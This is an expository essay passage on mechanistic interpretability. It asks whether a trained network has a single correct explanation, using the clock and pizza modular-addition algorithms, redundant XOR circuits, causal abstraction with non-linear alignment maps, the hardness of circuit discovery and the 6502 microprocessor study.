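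The essay describes it as very likely that an explanation exists, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found in a computation. Whether anyone can find the explanation is a separate question. The center hopes to search for explanations automatically, much as gradient descent searches for networks. This would work only if explaining a network is not much harder than training it, and the essay puts the chance of that at less than even.

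## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Even if every network has an explanation, we may not be able to tell from the evidence which explanation is right. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. For example, we can't identify the transmission rate of an epidemic from early case counts.

Neural networks trained on the same task may use different methods, so an explanation of one may be wrong for another. Several explanations may also fit a single network. Even if only one of them is right, finding it may take more computation than anyone has.

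### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition represents numbers as angles and, by their account, adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that some networks trained on the same task seem to use a different one, which they call the pizza algorithm.

Their networks added numbers modulo 59, but the difference is easier to see on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the angle for 1. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

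(cos 300° + cos 90°)/2 = 0.25

(sin 300° + sin 90°)/2 = 0.067

This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, half the angle for 1. For 5 + 8, which also equals 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

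The clock algorithm must multiply the sines and cosines of the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. It can roughly double an angle t because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The logits for a candidate answer c differ by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the signal weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

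| Sum | Clock logit for the right answer | Pizza logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 8 + 2, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

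The extra factor also helps identify which algorithm a network uses. In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In a standard transformer, the logit for the right answer depended much less on how far apart the two numbers were.

To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a mixture of the two kinds of attention:

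attention = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when α was low and the clock algorithm when it was high. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers attribute this to extra width improving the linear layers more than attention, since each attention weight is still a single number.

Many networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some networks arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

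### Whether there are really two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza networks differ in this way. They examined the neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU. If a network used the clock algorithm, these sums should already place all pairs with the same total at the same point on a circle. If it used the pizza algorithm, the pairs should fill a disc, since midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. The researchers tested one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found a disc in both.

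In their account, each neuron's weighted sum is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that differ between neurons. It adds a wave in a to a wave in b and multiplies nothing. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on φ and ψ, a group of such neurons can produce a disc or a torus (a doughnut shape) but not the clock's circle. They checked these conditions in a large number of trained networks and concluded that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

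If they are right, the best-known explanation of a trained network was wrong about one of its steps, despite passing many tests. Nanda and colleagues had found the sines and cosines of a + b in the neurons' activations after the ReLU, which is consistent with either account of how the network computes them. The outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured could still differ between networks that begin the computation in the same way.

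The two algorithms may still be the same at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. For example, the frequency k = 14 in Nanda and colleagues' network barely distinguished between 17, 25 and 33, which are 8 apart because 113/14 is about 8. Other frequencies favour other sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an algorithm has to specify.

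### Several circuits in one network

Suppose a single network contains both of the methods for exclusive or, counting and subtracting:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

An output above ¼ counts as true. There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep, and six of them give the right answer on all four pairs of 0s and 1s. Two of these six include no unnecessary neurons. One keeps h₁ and h₂, which count, and the other keeps h₃ and h₄, which subtract. The two pairs share no neurons, yet each reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

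A stricter test also requires that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. Both pairs fail this test, because removing either one leaves the other, which can still do the job. But four sets still pass, three of which contain only three neurons, so the stricter test doesn't leave a single explanation either.

Méloux and colleagues counted the valid explanations of small trained networks in another 2025 paper. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they tried two methods, one that finds a circuit and then interprets it, and one that proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

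A network can have many explanations that barely disagree. In the example, h₁ computes "or" if we read a positive activation as true, and "neither" if we read zero as true, but both readings predict the same behaviour. The counting and subtracting explanations do disagree, because they predict different behaviour for inputs other than 0 and 1.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports evidence of this problem beyond toy networks, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied language models from three families. It took groups of neurons of the kind researchers present as circuits and tested every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is plausible because many different changes could alter an answer the model is unsure of.

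*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, mainly because there are so many possible circuits. Suppose 40 components each add something to the difference between two logits. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them. If the totals lie between −10 and 10 and we round them to the nearest 0.001, only about 20,000 totals are possible, so on average almost seven million choices give the same total.

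Most such matches are coincidences, which testing the circuits on more prompts would reveal. Ten prompts allow about 10⁴³ combinations of totals, far more than the number of circuits in this example. But Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons form about 10¹³³¹⁶⁶ different sets, so some could still match by coincidence on thousands of prompts.

Researchers may also find different circuits because their methods are unreliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the example prompts with paraphrases can substantially change the circuit that a method finds. If either circuit fails on the prompts used to find the other, the method has a weakness. If both work on all the prompts, the network may have more than one circuit for the task.

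### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Researchers can rule out more explanations by testing each step of a proposed algorithm as well as its final answers. This is the idea behind causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same result as making the matching change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition as an equation, which in words is

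translation of (the network's state after a change) = the algorithm's state after the matching change

One of their examples takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and compares two comparisons:

B₁ = "x₁ equals x₂"

B₂ = "x₃ equals x₄"

answer = "B₁ equals B₂"

Their network for this task has the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) in its first layer, and the same pair for x₃ and x₄. The first two neurons are both zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so they are a natural match for B₁. An interchange intervention tests this match:

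1. Run the network on 0, 0, 1, 0. Here B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the answer is false.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 1, 1, where B₁ is false, and record the activations of the first two neurons.
3. Run it on 0, 0, 1, 0 again, but replace those two activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer is now true, as the algorithm predicts when B₁ and B₂ are both false.

The share of such tests in which the network agrees with the algorithm is the interchange intervention accuracy.

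A network that passes these tests can still fit more than one algorithm, depending on the translation. Geiger and colleagues describe another algorithm for the same task that stores B₁ and the final answer but not B₂. Comparing B₁ with the final answer gives B₂, so a simple translation turns one algorithm into the other.

### When any algorithm fits

An algorithm's variables may not line up with particular neurons, so researchers often look for them with an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variables. The usual choice is a linear map, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if researchers allowed any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task would then match every network that performs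 the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers changes that use values arising from real inputs, as in an interchange intervention. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the values that the algorithm's variables would take for that input. After those values are changed, the map can convert them back into activations that lead to the required output. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the perfect match is no evidence of how the network does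 the task.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the task of continuing sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, it perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It could also match fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. A perfect match is therefore not evidence that a network uses an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

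In practice, some algorithms were hard to match. One algorithm for the task of comparing two comparisons merely copied the first input before working out the answer, and it stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggested that those maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

One reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. With linear maps, accuracy on the names task roughly followed the language model's progress during training, as it should in a good test. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that don't store sequences that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

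Another safeguard is to test a map on new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that the question of which translations to accept is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They point out that philosophers had the same problem defining what it means for a physical system to run a program, because overly permissive definitions made the claim trivial. Researchers can also check, as with SAEs, whether the same kind of map does equally well on an untrained network.

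### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose researchers agreed on exactly what to look for, such as the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour. With four neurons, they could test all 16 sets, but each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether any method faster than testing every set works for every possible MLP.

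| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Find a circuit that works on one input and has at least one neuron it can't lose | Tractable |
| Find a neuron that is active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Tractable |

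A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a solution, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If the circuit has to work on every input, even checking a proposed circuit seems hard, because it could fail on any of an enormous number of inputs.

The third problem is much easier because the circuit need not be small. Suppose the neurons are removed one by one, in any order. If the output is right at the start and wrong once all the neurons are gone, then at some point removing a single neuron must make it wrong. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 19 runs for 442,368 neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form a circuit that fails without that neuron, but the circuit may contain thousands of others that it doesn't need.

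These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Such proofs typically encode a difficult puzzle in a network's weights, and gradient descent may never produce a network like that. Training is also hard in the worst case, even for some networks with only three neurons, yet gradient descent regularly succeeds. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues, for example, did not prove that their circuits of about 200 neurons were the smallest that would work.

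However, Adolfi and colleagues also showed that many of the problems stay hard when the network has limited depth or when an approximate answer is enough. Anyone who argues that real networks are an easier special case would have to identify a property of trained networks that makes the search easy. The researchers doubt that we can assume such a property exists.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A method can also fail on a system whose correct explanation is already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They had a complete simulation of its 3,510 transistors and could change any part of it. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

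In one experiment, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 kept some games from starting but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

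That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors are parts of simple, general components such as adders, and one game may happen to need a component that another doesn't. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed could either be specialised for that game or do something general that the other two games don't require. Testing more games could distinguish these explanations. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would also have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

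The same caution applies to ablating neurons. If removing a neuron harms a model's answers about France but not about Spain or Italy, the neuron may represent France, or it may do something more general that the model needed only for the questions about France.

The chip also shows that full access to a system does not guarantee an explanation of it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. The chip has all these advantages, and the methods still didn't reveal how it works. Engineers do have an excellent explanation of the chip at several levels: transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to the unit that does arithmetic. They know this because they designed the chip that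 way, whereas nobody designed the internal organisation of a trained network. Potts accepts that current methods may prove inadequate but expects that researchers can find better ones.

### When several explanations are acceptable

Explaining a chip in terms of adders is compatible with explaining it in terms of transistors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* makes a similar point about neural networks. Descriptions of single neurons, of circuits and of patterns across many neurons are compatible because they describe the computation at different scales. The Chinese remainder theorem and the detailed formulas for modular addition could also describe the same computation at different scales.

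Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation might be good enough if it predicts what a network will do or lets people control it. If an explanation must be unique, they suggest using stricter criteria or requiring it to pass several different kinds of test.

The network with two exclusive-or circuits shows why the purpose matters. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers for inputs of 0 and 1. But someone who wanted to remove the network's ability to compute exclusive or would need to know about both, because disabling one would leave the other working. Neither circuit reliably predicts the network's behaviour on other inputs. The network's answer matches only the subtracting circuit's for inputs of 2 and 0, and only the counting circuit's for 2 and 1.

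A better explanation of the whole network than either circuit alone is therefore that it contains both and adds their outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a large language model in which several parallel pathways similarly contribute the same answer, each using a different part of the text. Anyone who wants to stop a model from producing a particular answer would have to find all such pathways, even if any one of them is enough to explain how the model could have produced it.
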